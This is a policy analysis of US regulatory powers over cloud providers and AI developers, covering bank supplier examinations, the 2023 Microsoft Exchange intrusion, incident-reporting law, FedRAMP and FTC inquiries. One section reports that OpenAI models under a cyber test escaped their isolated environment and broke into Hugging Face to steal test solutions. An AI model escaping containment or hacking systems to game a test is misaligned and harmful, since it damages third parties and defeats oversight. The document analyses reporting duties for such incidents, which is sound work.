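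The Act let the examiners in, but they still had to negotiate with Amazon over which documents they could keep. Amazon was reasonably concerned that documents describing the defenses of a data center shared by many companies would be very useful to an attacker. The regulators have since moved some way toward Amazon's view. In July 2026 they said they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination material, partly by reviewing it on site, and would tell banks within 72 hours if such data were compromised (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). On-site review is safer, but it makes it harder for examiners to compare one company's records with another's.

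Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs* (2019) cites a November report that, after the visit, the Federal Reserve was still considering whether to begin examining banks' data-storage suppliers. The Fed later began hiring staff to examine firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft on site. The number of examinations that followed is not public.

### What the Treasury found in 2023

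The Treasury's report on banks and the cloud covers the whole financial sector and imposes no requirements. It identifies six problems: poor transparency, a shortage of skilled staff and good tools, exposure to outages, concentration in a few providers, weak bargaining power and conflicting foreign rules.

Large, early customers were often satisfied with the information cloud companies gave them, but some other institutions did not know how many data centers they depended on until one failed. Cloud companies said that repeated physical audits added little assurance and were hard to accommodate at scale. Banks also could not easily protect themselves by using several clouds. No institution told the U.S. Treasury that it could run core operations on more than one public cloud at the same time.

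The finding on concentration is the most relevant to a regulator. Financial institutions had no common way to measure their critical uses of the cloud, so officials could not add them up. Each agency could see only the firms it supervised, not the whole network of dependencies. A training run split between two providers would raise much the same problem.

The Treasury promised to work on such a measure, hold exercises with the industry and improve coordination. It also launched an interagency steering committee, as announced in *New Treasury Report Assesses Opportunities, Challenges Facing Financial Sector Cloud-Based Technology Adoption* (U.S. Treasury, 2023). In July 2024, the Treasury and an industry council published a shared vocabulary and voluntary guides for banks and cloud companies. These steps gave no agency new legal powers.

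### The proposal to designate cloud providers as systemically important

Representatives Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez had already suggested a stronger approach. In August 2019, they asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, to consider designating AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as systemically important financial market utilities. These utilities are the clearing houses and payment systems on which other financial firms depend, and eight had the designation at the time. Under Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve can set risk-management standards for designated utilities, examine them and take enforcement action.

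The test requires that a company be a financial market utility and that its failure threaten to spread serious liquidity or credit problems through the financial system. The letter, reprinted in *Velázquez, Porter Urge FSOC to Oversee Tech Giants* (Office of Rep. Nydia Velázquez, 2019), makes a good case on the second requirement. Bank of America planned to deliver 80% of its technology functions on virtual platforms and the public cloud, and could not have moved quickly to Amazon if Microsoft failed. The letter also dismissed the April examination as a "perfunctory review" of documents that Amazon had selected.

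The first part is hard for a cloud provider to meet. A financial market utility manages or operates a multilateral system for transferring, clearing or settling payments, securities or other financial transactions. A cloud company rents out computers that someone else may use to operate such a system. The letter conceded that the providers "may not process monetary transactions directly" but argued that they make those transactions possible. Electricity companies also make them possible. FSOC took up the question that November. According to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Brian Callanan, the Treasury's general counsel, advised that no cloud provider then qualified under the "plain meaning of the statute", though new business models might change that.

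Campaigners renewed the request in 2021, without success. After *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to defer to a broader reading of the law. FSOC can also designate nonbank financial companies, but only those that earn at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85% of their assets in them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google fall far below both thresholds, so FSOC can't designate them under that power either.

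Under a narrower provision of Title VIII, a designated utility's supervisor may examine how a supplier provides a service that is "integral" to the utility. That power may prove more useful than designation, because CME, which runs a designated clearing house, began moving its systems to Google Cloud under a 2021 agreement.

### The October 2025 outage and the policies of 2026

On October 20, 2025, a fault in AWS's northern Virginia region disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. Amazon traced it to software that manages the network addresses of one of its databases, which many of its other services relied on. People had trouble using Venmo, Coinbase, Robinhood and several banks in Britain. The Treasury's report had described this kind of failure and noted an earlier disruption in the same region in December 2021.

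None of the three American bank regulators appears to have announced an examination, an order or a new rule in response to the outage. It lasted well beyond four hours, so Amazon probably had to notify any bank whose covered services were disrupted, but such notices are private.

European authorities have gone further. In November 2025, EU regulators named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical suppliers to finance and brought them under direct supervision, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The law they used had applied since January, so it was not a reaction to the outage. Britain followed in July 2026 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies must run resilience tests, assess themselves periodically and report major incidents, although regulators will spend the first year mapping risks more than enforcing rules. IBTimes UK's *Banking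 Outages Put Big Tech in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that the British regime covers only the important services these companies sell to the financial sector.

American policy in 2026 has focused on core providers, the companies whose software smaller banks use to run their accounts. *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (OCC, 2025) asked for comments on ideas that included sharing parts of suppliers' examination reports with more banks. In *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025), Covington expected a debate over whether the OCC had the power to carry out some of the other ideas, such as a public database of banks' experiences with suppliers.

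On September 11, 2026, the regulators proposed closer oversight of core providers. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the regulators' complaint that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency. Campbell refers to a proposed rule, but the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists proposed guidance on third-party risk and an interagency statement on supervision. Guidance sets out what the agencies expect for banks and examiners but, unlike a rule, is not binding. The proposals would probably affect cloud companies indirectly, because many core providers now rent computing from them.

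But the agencies have also raised the threshold for criticizing the banks they supervise, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged them to drop those policies because of growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### What the model would need to reach a training run

Suppose a bank keeps its accounts in one of the two data centers where a developer is training a model using 10^26 operations. Examiners can check whether the backup power would keep the accounts online and whether other customers could break into them, but they cannot ask what the developer is computing in the next hall. According to the U.S. Treasury, their authority does not extend to "the service provider more generally".

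If a bank rented chips to train its own model for a covered service, such as processing its transactions, bank examiners could examine that work at the cloud company. If an AI developer sold a bank a model that does clerical or bookkeeping tasks, examiners could review how the model performs for the bank. They might argue that this includes the model's training, since they could ask a bank how it had built a model of its own. But the Act covers the performance of a service for a bank, and the developer trained the model for all its customers, probably before the bank signed a contract. The argument would be even weaker for the developer's next model, which no bank has bought.

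A comparable statute for AI would therefore need a different trigger, and several of its other terms would have to change as well.

| | Bank Service Company Act | Statute that reaches the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A bank or its affiliate outsources a covered service | A developer starts a run above the threshold, on rented chips or its own |
| Notice | From the bank, within 30 days | From the developer and every compute provider, with enough detail to match their reports |
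| Examination | How the supplier performs that service | Records, staff and sites involved in the run |
| Rules | Whatever the agencies need to administer the Act | Also how to count operations and when separate rentals form one run |
| Penalties | Clearest against the bank | Against the developer and the provider directly |

The Act lets examiners treat a supplier's work as if the bank had done it, which gives them a great deal of power because Congress already requires banks to obtain charters, submit to examination and operate safely. No federal law places an AI developer under comparable supervision, so a statute that copied this wording and let officials examine a cloud provider "as if" the developer were doing the work would give them almost nothing to enforce. Congress would first have to regulate the developer, including when it trains in its own data center, and say what an examiner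 should look for. Under a pure reporting law, the examiner might only need to check that the reported number of operations is correct.

The statute would also have to settle whether an agency can keep copies of a company's documents, which Amazon and the Federal Reserve argued about in 2019. To add up the computing used in a training run split between two competing cloud providers, an agency must compare their records. That would be very difficult if it could only read each company's records on that company's laptop, so it needs an explicit right to copy and keep them, with penalties for officials who leak them.

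## Cloud security: the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, incident reporting and federal purchasing rules

The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote the most detailed public account of a security failure at an American cloud provider. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to study major cyber incidents, and it was loosely modeled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. The board was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and its members were federal officials and private security experts. It had no legal right to inspect cloud providers. Federal Reserve examiners did have that right, although the Fed still had to negotiate with Amazon over documents in 2019.

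### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people who used Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The hackers belonged to a group with ties to the Chinese government, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the American ambassador to China and a member of Congress. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

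After a user logs in, the email service issues a token, a piece of data that proves the user's identity, so the user doesn't have to enter a password for every message. The service signs the token with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone who has the key can make tokens in anybody's name. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a separate flaw in Microsoft's software, tokens signed with it also worked for business and government accounts, so the hackers could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

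The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert based on a log of mailbox access, which was available only to customers who paid for a premium license. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, but nine months later it still didn't know how they had done it.

Microsoft also could not simply give officials a list of the victims, because the law and its contracts limited what it could share without the victims' consent. For some personal accounts, it advised the government to get a warrant. A statute requiring cloud providers to report large training runs would have to lift such restrictions for the records it covered.

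### What the board blamed and recommended

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and blamed Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, and had not finished building a system to replace them automatically. As a result, a key due for retirement in March 2021 still worked in 2023. Other large providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, recorded tokens in a database where possible, so that it could recognize one it had never issued.

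The board was also troubled by what Microsoft told the public. In a September 2023 post, the company said the key had probably leaked through a copy of a crashed system's memory. It soon found that it had no evidence of the key in any such copy, and in November it admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate. It did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause could not accurately judge their own risk.

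The board made 25 recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive to publish a plan and timetable for security reforms, and to consider delaying new features in the meantime. It asked all cloud companies to provide security logs at no extra charge and to tell the government about suspected attacks by foreign states, "even in the absence of a regulatory obligation to report". It also proposed that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), DHS's civilian cybersecurity agency, check every year which of the recommended practices the major providers followed. CISA would publish the results and name any company that refused to answer.

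None of this was binding. The executive order gave the board no power to regulate anyone or demand evidence. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), an official FAQ, confirms that the board had no subpoena power and relied on voluntary cooperation. The Biden administration had asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power.

Microsoft cooperated anyway, and its chief executive later told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the order and later sat on the board, counts this as a considerable success for such a young body (*What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, 2025). But Microsoft had unusually strong reasons to help, since the victims included senior officials of the US government, one of its largest customers. Greene expects other companies to be less forthcoming and wants the board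 to have a tightly controlled power to compel cooperation.

### An empty board and two bills

On January 20, 2025, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into at least nine telecommunications companies. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo that presented the dismissals as a way to end the "misuse of resources". The Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee argued that the department's new leaders should be free to decide the board's future.

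A month later, the nominee for deputy secretary said that DHS would bring the board back "at the right time", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. President Trump left the order that created the board in place. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found the seats still empty in November 2026. Microsoft's email service had just failed worldwide for most of a day, and Microsoft provided the public explanation.

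Members of Congress have proposed two replacements. Senator Edward Markey's September 2026 bill would create an independent five-member board with subpoena power that would publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that this board would have no regulatory or enforcement authority.

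The House bill has supporters in both parties, but it may put the board in the wrong place. Greene says that perhaps the biggest mistake in the old board's design was that it was not visibly independent from CISA. During the Salt Typhoon attacks, companies hesitated to accept CISA's help because they feared that whatever they told its technicians would reach the investigators. Greene spent weeks assuring them that it would not. Any agency that both assists AI developers in an emergency and investigates them afterward could have the same problem.

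### CISA's powers and the incident reporting act

Federal policy divides the country's critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency. Cloud companies belong to the information technology sector, which DHS leads through CISA. In this role, CISA mostly shares warnings, publishes advice and helps victims who ask, rather than regulating companies. Another House bill from November would write the department's role into statute but leave it largely cooperative.

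CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies. In April 2024, after Russian hackers had stolen correspondence from Microsoft's own email system, CISA ordered the affected agencies to examine the stolen messages and reset exposed passwords. It had no comparable power to order Microsoft to repair its system. Since 2021 CISA has also been able to subpoena internet companies to identify the owner of a vulnerable device, but only to warn that owner. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) complains that CISA has had no permanent director since January 2025.

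Congress created a stronger power in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. A covered company will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If CISA has reason to think, even just from news reports, that a company has failed to report, CISA can request the information. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena. The Justice Department can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and a company that defies the court can be punished for contempt.

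The act sets no fine for missing the deadline, but it gives companies a reason to report. Regulators generally cannot base action against a company on its own report, whereas CISA may give regulators and prosecutors facts it obtains by subpoena.

Congress left CISA to define which companies the act covers. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that would apply to about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). An organization in one of the 16 sectors would be covered if it exceeded the federal size limit for a small business in its industry or met a separate test for its sector. One of the tests for the information technology sector would cover any company that knowingly supplies information technology products or services to the federal government.

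The large cloud companies would qualify on both grounds. The proposal has no category for AI developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic would probably qualify too, because both are far above the size limit and have sold their services to federal agencies. Whether a developer without federal customers qualifies would depend more on the size test. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that CISA has asked whether to change or drop that test.

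The proposed rule would also cover break-ins that reach a company through its cloud provider. After an attack like the one in 2023, CISA could therefore receive reports from Microsoft and each covered customer and compare them. Comparing them would have helped in 2023, when one customer had the decisive evidence.

The act does not require anyone to report incidents until the final rule takes effect. Industry groups objected that the proposed rule covered too many companies and would flood CISA with minor incidents. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. The review was still going on when MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) appeared in November, and the rule does not seem to have come out by the start of December. National Law Review's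 *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027.

Even then, the rule would not help an agency learn about a training run of 10^26 operations, because a developer that trains a model without a breach has no incident to report.

### FedRAMP and the power of a large customer

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets the security checks that a cloud service generally has to pass before it can hold a federal agency's data. The White House budget office created the program in 2011, the General Services Administration runs it, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The program has three levels of requirements, based on how much damage a breach could do. At the middle level, a provider must meet more than 300 security controls, such as rules on who may log in and how long it keeps its records.

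An independent assessor usually tests the controls, and an agency that wants to use the service reviews the results and decides whether to authorize it. Other agencies can then rely on that work instead of repeating it. The provider has to keep checking its system. Under a long-standing FedRAMP deadline, it must also report security incidents within one hour of identifying them.

A provider that accepts these terms gives the government much of the power a regulator would have. The provider must follow detailed controls, undergo inspection by the assessor, and submit reports. If the government suspends or withdraws the authorization, the company loses its federal sales of that service. The Justice Department can also sue a contractor that knowingly misstates its security, under a fraud statute that allows triple damages.

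Defense contractors, too, must use a cloud service that meets a FedRAMP standard or its equivalent if they keep sensitive military information in the cloud. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims about its security under federal contracts, including an allegation that it had used a cloud provider that did not meet the Pentagon's requirements.

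A big customer can sometimes get a supplier to change faster than a rule can. After the 2023 intrusion, CISA pressed Microsoft to stop charging extra for the logs used to detect the intrusion, and Microsoft agreed to provide them to standard customers, including private ones.

But the intrusion exposed two weaknesses in the program. First, Microsoft's government email service was already authorized, and the board found that federal rules did not consistently require sound handling of signing keys. Assessors could therefore approve the service without examining the practice that failed. Second, Microsoft kept its authorization afterward. Agencies that depend on one company's email can hardly stop using it, so the threat of revoking authorization, the heaviest penalty, is least credible against the providers agencies rely on most. The board suggested more moderate steps, such as special reviews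 after serious incidents and regular reexamination of old authorizations.

FedRAMP covers only services sold to the government because each authorization applies to a defined system of machines, software and staff that handle federal data. A company can put its government customers in a separate cloud and run the rest of its business under other rules. Even where agencies and private customers share a data center, the assessor checks whether an intruder could reach the agency's files. Even if both providers in the split training run were authorized, neither would have to tell FedRAMP what the developer was computing.

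The White House could try to require every cloud company that sells to the government to report all its customers' large training runs. But the president's authority over purchasing comes from a statute about economy and efficiency in federal procurement. Several appeals courts decided in 2022 and 2023 that this authority probably did not let President Biden require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A report on a private customer's AI model would have a similarly weak connection to what the government was buying. A requirement that applied only to models sold to agencies would be much easier to defend, but it would not cover models that developers used internally or sold only to private customers.

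### Who was owed a report on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off their usual safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of solutions to the test. The intrusion lasted about four days, and Hugging Face contained it before OpenAI got in touch, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Hendrix's *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on July 16 and that OpenAI announced a few days later that its models were responsible.

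Several federal rules could in principle have required a report.

| Rule | Who must report, to whom and by when | Did it apply in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 incident reporting act | A covered company that suffers an incident, to CISA, within 72 hours | No, the rule was not final |
| Securities disclosure | A public company, to investors through the Securities and Exchange Commission, within four business days of finding the incident material | No, neither company's shares were publicly traded |
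| Defense contracts | A contractor, to the Pentagon, within 72 hours of discovery | Only if the attack affected covered military information or systems |
| FedRAMP | An authorized provider, to CISA and its agency customers, within one hour | Only if the attack affected an authorized service |

The last two rows depend on contracts and systems that are partly confidential. Public accounts describe an internal OpenAI test, stolen credentials and the theft of test solutions from Hugging Face, and do not mention federal data. It therefore appears that neither company had to report the attack to any federal body. The bank regulators' rule on suppliers would at most have required a notice to banks. The Federal Trade Commission can use its 2026 inquiry into AI developers to demand answers about past events, but the inquiry does not require developers to report future ones. Incident reports under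 state law go to state officials.

The answer could easily have been different if the models had entered a federal contractor's network instead. In that case, the duty to report would have come from the victim's contract, regardless of who built the model. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from former officials and security experts that contractors and old government systems offer similar ways in.

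Under the incident reporting act, too, the first report would come from the victim. If CISA's proposed rule had been in force and Hugging Face had met the size test, the company would probably have had to report to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that the break-in had happened. That report could have described an attack by autonomous AI agents, as the company's public statement did, but Hugging Face might not yet have known whose agents they were. OpenAI had fuller evidence, but it is doubtful that it would have had to report. It could have argued that the incident happened to Hugging Face, and that its own models' escape from a test it had authorized was not an intrusion into its systems. CISA could not readily have subpoenaed OpenAI either, because its subpoena power applies to covered companies that have suffered an incident and failed to report it.

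Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, objects that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the incident within days. Microsoft also published an explanation promptly in 2023, but left it uncorrected for six months while a federal board was asking questions. European law puts a reporting duty on the developer itself. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, though he warns that future incidents may not be.

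## The Federal Trade Commission and the market power of cloud providers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law across most of the American economy. Its founding statute, from 1914, covers cloud companies and AI developers as it does most other businesses, so the FTC can investigate them even if they don't serve banks, hold federal contracts or provide telephone service. It can also require a company to answer questions in writing even when it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law, which the FCC, the bank regulators and CISA cannot do with an ordinary AI developer.

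### Three powers

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A training run on its own seldom raises an issue of deception or unfairness. The FTC has a case only once a company makes a claim about the model, sells it, or allows it to harm someone.

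The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first violation of section 5. It must first obtain an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek a penalty of more than $50,000 for each breach. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 order. These orders often last 20 years and can require outside assessments and regular reports. The FTC could therefore use one to supervise a single AI developer closely, but it would first need a case against that developer.

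The second power is antitrust enforcement, which the FTC shares with the Justice Department. The agency can challenge mergers and investments that may substantially lessen competition, and companies that build or protect a monopoly by improper means. Buyers must notify both agencies before large acquisitions, but this requirement generally covers only voting shares. Amazon and Google reportedly hold nonvoting shares in Anthropic. The FTC could still challenge such a stake, but it might have to rely on news reports to learn of it.

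Section 6(b) lets the agency demand "annual or special" reports on a company's business, conduct, management and relations with other companies. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a 6(b) study needs no specific law enforcement purpose. Another section lets the agency copy the documents of a company under investigation.

The FTC is much weaker as a rulemaker. Before it can ban an unfair or deceptive practice across an industry, it has to show that the practice is widespread and follow a procedure that can take years. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's rule against noncompete agreements, holding that the agency had no power to write substantive rules on unfair competition. The FTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

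### The exclusion for common carriers

Section 5 does not apply to common carriers under the Communications Act, and section 6(b) has a similar exception. Congress left those companies to specialist regulators. In 2018, in a case against AT&T, the Ninth Circuit held that the exclusion covers only what a company does as a common carrier, so the FTC can still pursue a telephone company over its other products.

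When the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, the FTC lost its authority over the sale of internet access. It regained that authority when the FCC reversed the decision. If the rental of computing became common carriage in the same way, the FCC would gain the power to regulate it, and the FTC would lose the power to sue over it or demand reports about it. The FTC might keep its authority over Amazon's sale of a finished AI model, while the FCC gained authority over Amazon's rental of the chips the model runs on.

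After the Sixth Circuit's decision, the FCC probably can't make that change by itself, but Congress could. Some proposals would require cloud companies to treat customers neutrally, much as a carrier must. A separate cloud statute would not trigger the exclusion unless it made the companies carriers under the Communications Act. Congress could also state that both agencies have authority.

### How concentrated the market is

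In March 2023, the FTC asked the public about cloud companies' market power, contracts and security. By November it had summarized complaints about restrictive software licenses, charges for moving data out of a cloud, and contracts that required minimum spending. Engine, a group that represents startups, reported that none of the startups it surveyed ran their own servers. The request did not lead to a rule.

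AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together hold 61% of the world market, according to the 2026 figures given earlier. Ramzanali put their share at two-thirds in early 2024, so it has slipped as specialist clouds have grown. He compares that two-thirds with the shares of the three largest American airlines (63%) and the three largest commercial banks (35%). The three companies also run about six in ten of the world's AI data centers.

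Antitrust agencies often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. The 2026 shares give a total somewhat below 1,400, and the 2023 federal merger guidelines set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800. Courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market, and AWS has about a quarter. A monopoly case based on cloud sales alone would therefore be hard to win. A narrower market, such as clusters large enough to train a frontier model, would look more concentrated, but the FTC would have to persuade a court that it is a separate market.

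Market share also understates the providers' power over customers who cannot easily leave. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched each year. FTC staff found that AI developers face contractual barriers to switching, such as exclusivity terms and spending commitments, as well as technical ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design AI chips that customers can use only through that company's cloud, and software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. Nvidia's widely used CUDA software works only with Nvidia's chips.

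These barriers have a mixed effect on oversight. A developer that has tuned its code for Amazon's chips would struggle to split a training run between Amazon and a second provider, and a threat to close its account would be serious. A developer that uses Nvidia's chips can switch to many more providers.

### The Microsoft investigation

The FTC's main cloud case is an investigation of Microsoft that began in November 2024, near the end of Lina Khan's time as chair, and continued under her successor, Andrew Ferguson. The investigation avoids the problem of market share by starting from Windows and Office, where Microsoft is much stronger than in cloud computing. Investigators want to know whether Microsoft's licenses make these programs more expensive or less useful on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft introduced the main licensing restrictions in 2019.

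News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*, which relays Bloomberg reporting, describes the FTC's first demand for information. About a third of the questions concerned AI. The agency asked for data going back to 2016, including what Microsoft spent on training models and where it was short of data center capacity. It also looked into whether the investment in OpenAI had led Microsoft to drop AI projects of its own.

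In February 2026, the agency widened the inquiry. It had sent demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors and was asking how Microsoft bundles AI and security software with its other products (Sophia, *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals*). In October, American technology managers were still calling for regulators to step in. Many said in a survey that they used Azure mainly to avoid financial penalties (Woollacott, 2026, *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties*). Microsoft has attributed some of the difficulties to technical differences between companies' systems. The FTC appears not to have brought a case by December 2026.

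If the FTC brings a case and wins, the likely remedy is a change in software licenses, which would not provide information about training runs. The change might even make a future AI regulator's job harder. Customers who can move freely between clouds will probably spread their work across more of them, which should lower prices and improve resilience but would leave the regulator with more records to combine.

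### What the study of AI partnerships found

In January 2024, the FTC used section 6(b) to examine three partnerships in which a cloud company had invested in an AI developer. It sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. The staff report appeared a year later, three days before the change of administration. It gives these publicly reported amounts:

| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's commitment to spend on that company's cloud |
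|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money thus returns to the investor as payment for computing, which the staff call circular spending. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated them. One provider reasoned that it risked little by building data centers for its partner, because it could use the machines itself or rent them to others if the partner ran out of money.

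Deals between cloud companies and AI developers have since grown larger. After OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A month later, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Azure. Amazon and Google had already invested in Anthropic, so the three largest cloud companies are now all investors in it. All three also develop their own AI models.

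The report makes no finding that anyone broke the law, and it describes itself as neither a legal nor an economic analysis. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, considers the report's significance under the new administration uncertain. The report is valuable mostly for the private documents, which show how much a cloud company can learn about a developer it funds.

### A monitor with a stake in the developer

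FTC staff found that some cloud companies see far more of their AI partners' work than a provider normally sees of a customer's. Some deals gave the cloud company access to the developer's models, training methods or source code, and at least one let the two companies place engineers in each other's teams. One provider received weekly revenue figures. Another called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI would need from data centers.

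These companies would be unusually well-informed monitors, but reporting a partner could cost them money. Suppose the law requires a provider to report any run above 10^26 operations, and the agency may delay a run that worries it. A report on a partner could lower the value of the provider's shares and delay its income from the cloud contract. The provider might count operations in a way that favors the partner, or accept the partner's claim that two rentals were separate projects. Such lenient judgments are more likely than the outright collusion that Heim and colleagues feared, and much harder to prove.

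Cloud providers may also be tempted to use oversight duties against competitors. Google sells Gemini and rents chips to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with it. A duty to check what Anthropic is training would give Google a lawful reason to ask about a rival's next model. The staff report describes a provider that planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and it warns that providers could use what they learn to build competing products. A provider could also apply the rules more strictly to rivals than to its partner.

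These dangers are smallest for facts that providers have little discretion in reporting. A company has to bill for the chips it rents out, its auditors check its revenue, and lying to a federal agency is a crime. A sensible rule would therefore require providers to submit billing records and standard readings from their machines, bar them from using the reports for their own products, and have the agency ask the developer about the model itself. The agency could then compare the two accounts. Some proposals go further and would stop cloud companies from owning AI developers. None of these measures helps when a company like Google trains on its own machines.

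### Accuracy claims and the inquiry of 2026

In 2026, the FTC turned from cloud contracts to AI developers. Executive Order 14365, which assigned the FCC its disclosure task, also directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". The agency published a proposed policy statement on July 1, almost four months late.

The proposal starts from the way companies advertise AI as an accurate tool that serves the user's purposes. Under this reasoning, a company misleads its customers if it steers answers toward another goal, such as an ideological one, without clearly telling them. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) notes that this applies even if the company made the change to comply with state law.

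*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) finds almost no argument for preemption in the FTC's statement. The agency's deception theory concerns what a company claims about its model, so a company could obey both the state and the FTC by disclosing what it had done. Moriarty also doubts that the FTC can treat silence as deception so broadly. In *International Harvester* (1984), the agency refused to treat a mere failure to mention a danger as deception because doing so would have had almost no limit. A policy statement would in any case bind no one, and this one was still only a proposal at the end of November.

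The same reasoning could apply to claims about safety. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, but doesn't, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. That would give voluntary commitments some legal force. But a company could lower its legal risk by promising less, and the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers.

On September 30, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI organizations over risks to consumers. The inquiry had begun in the summer, when developers were disclosing incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it includes METR, a nonprofit that had helped both companies analyze such incidents. On October 14, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long. *The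 FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) lists the subjects as security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

The agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26 and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. By early November it had announced no action against either developer, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Ferguson has said that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause, and that the logs showed the systems following instructions. That view would make it harder for a developer to blame its model.

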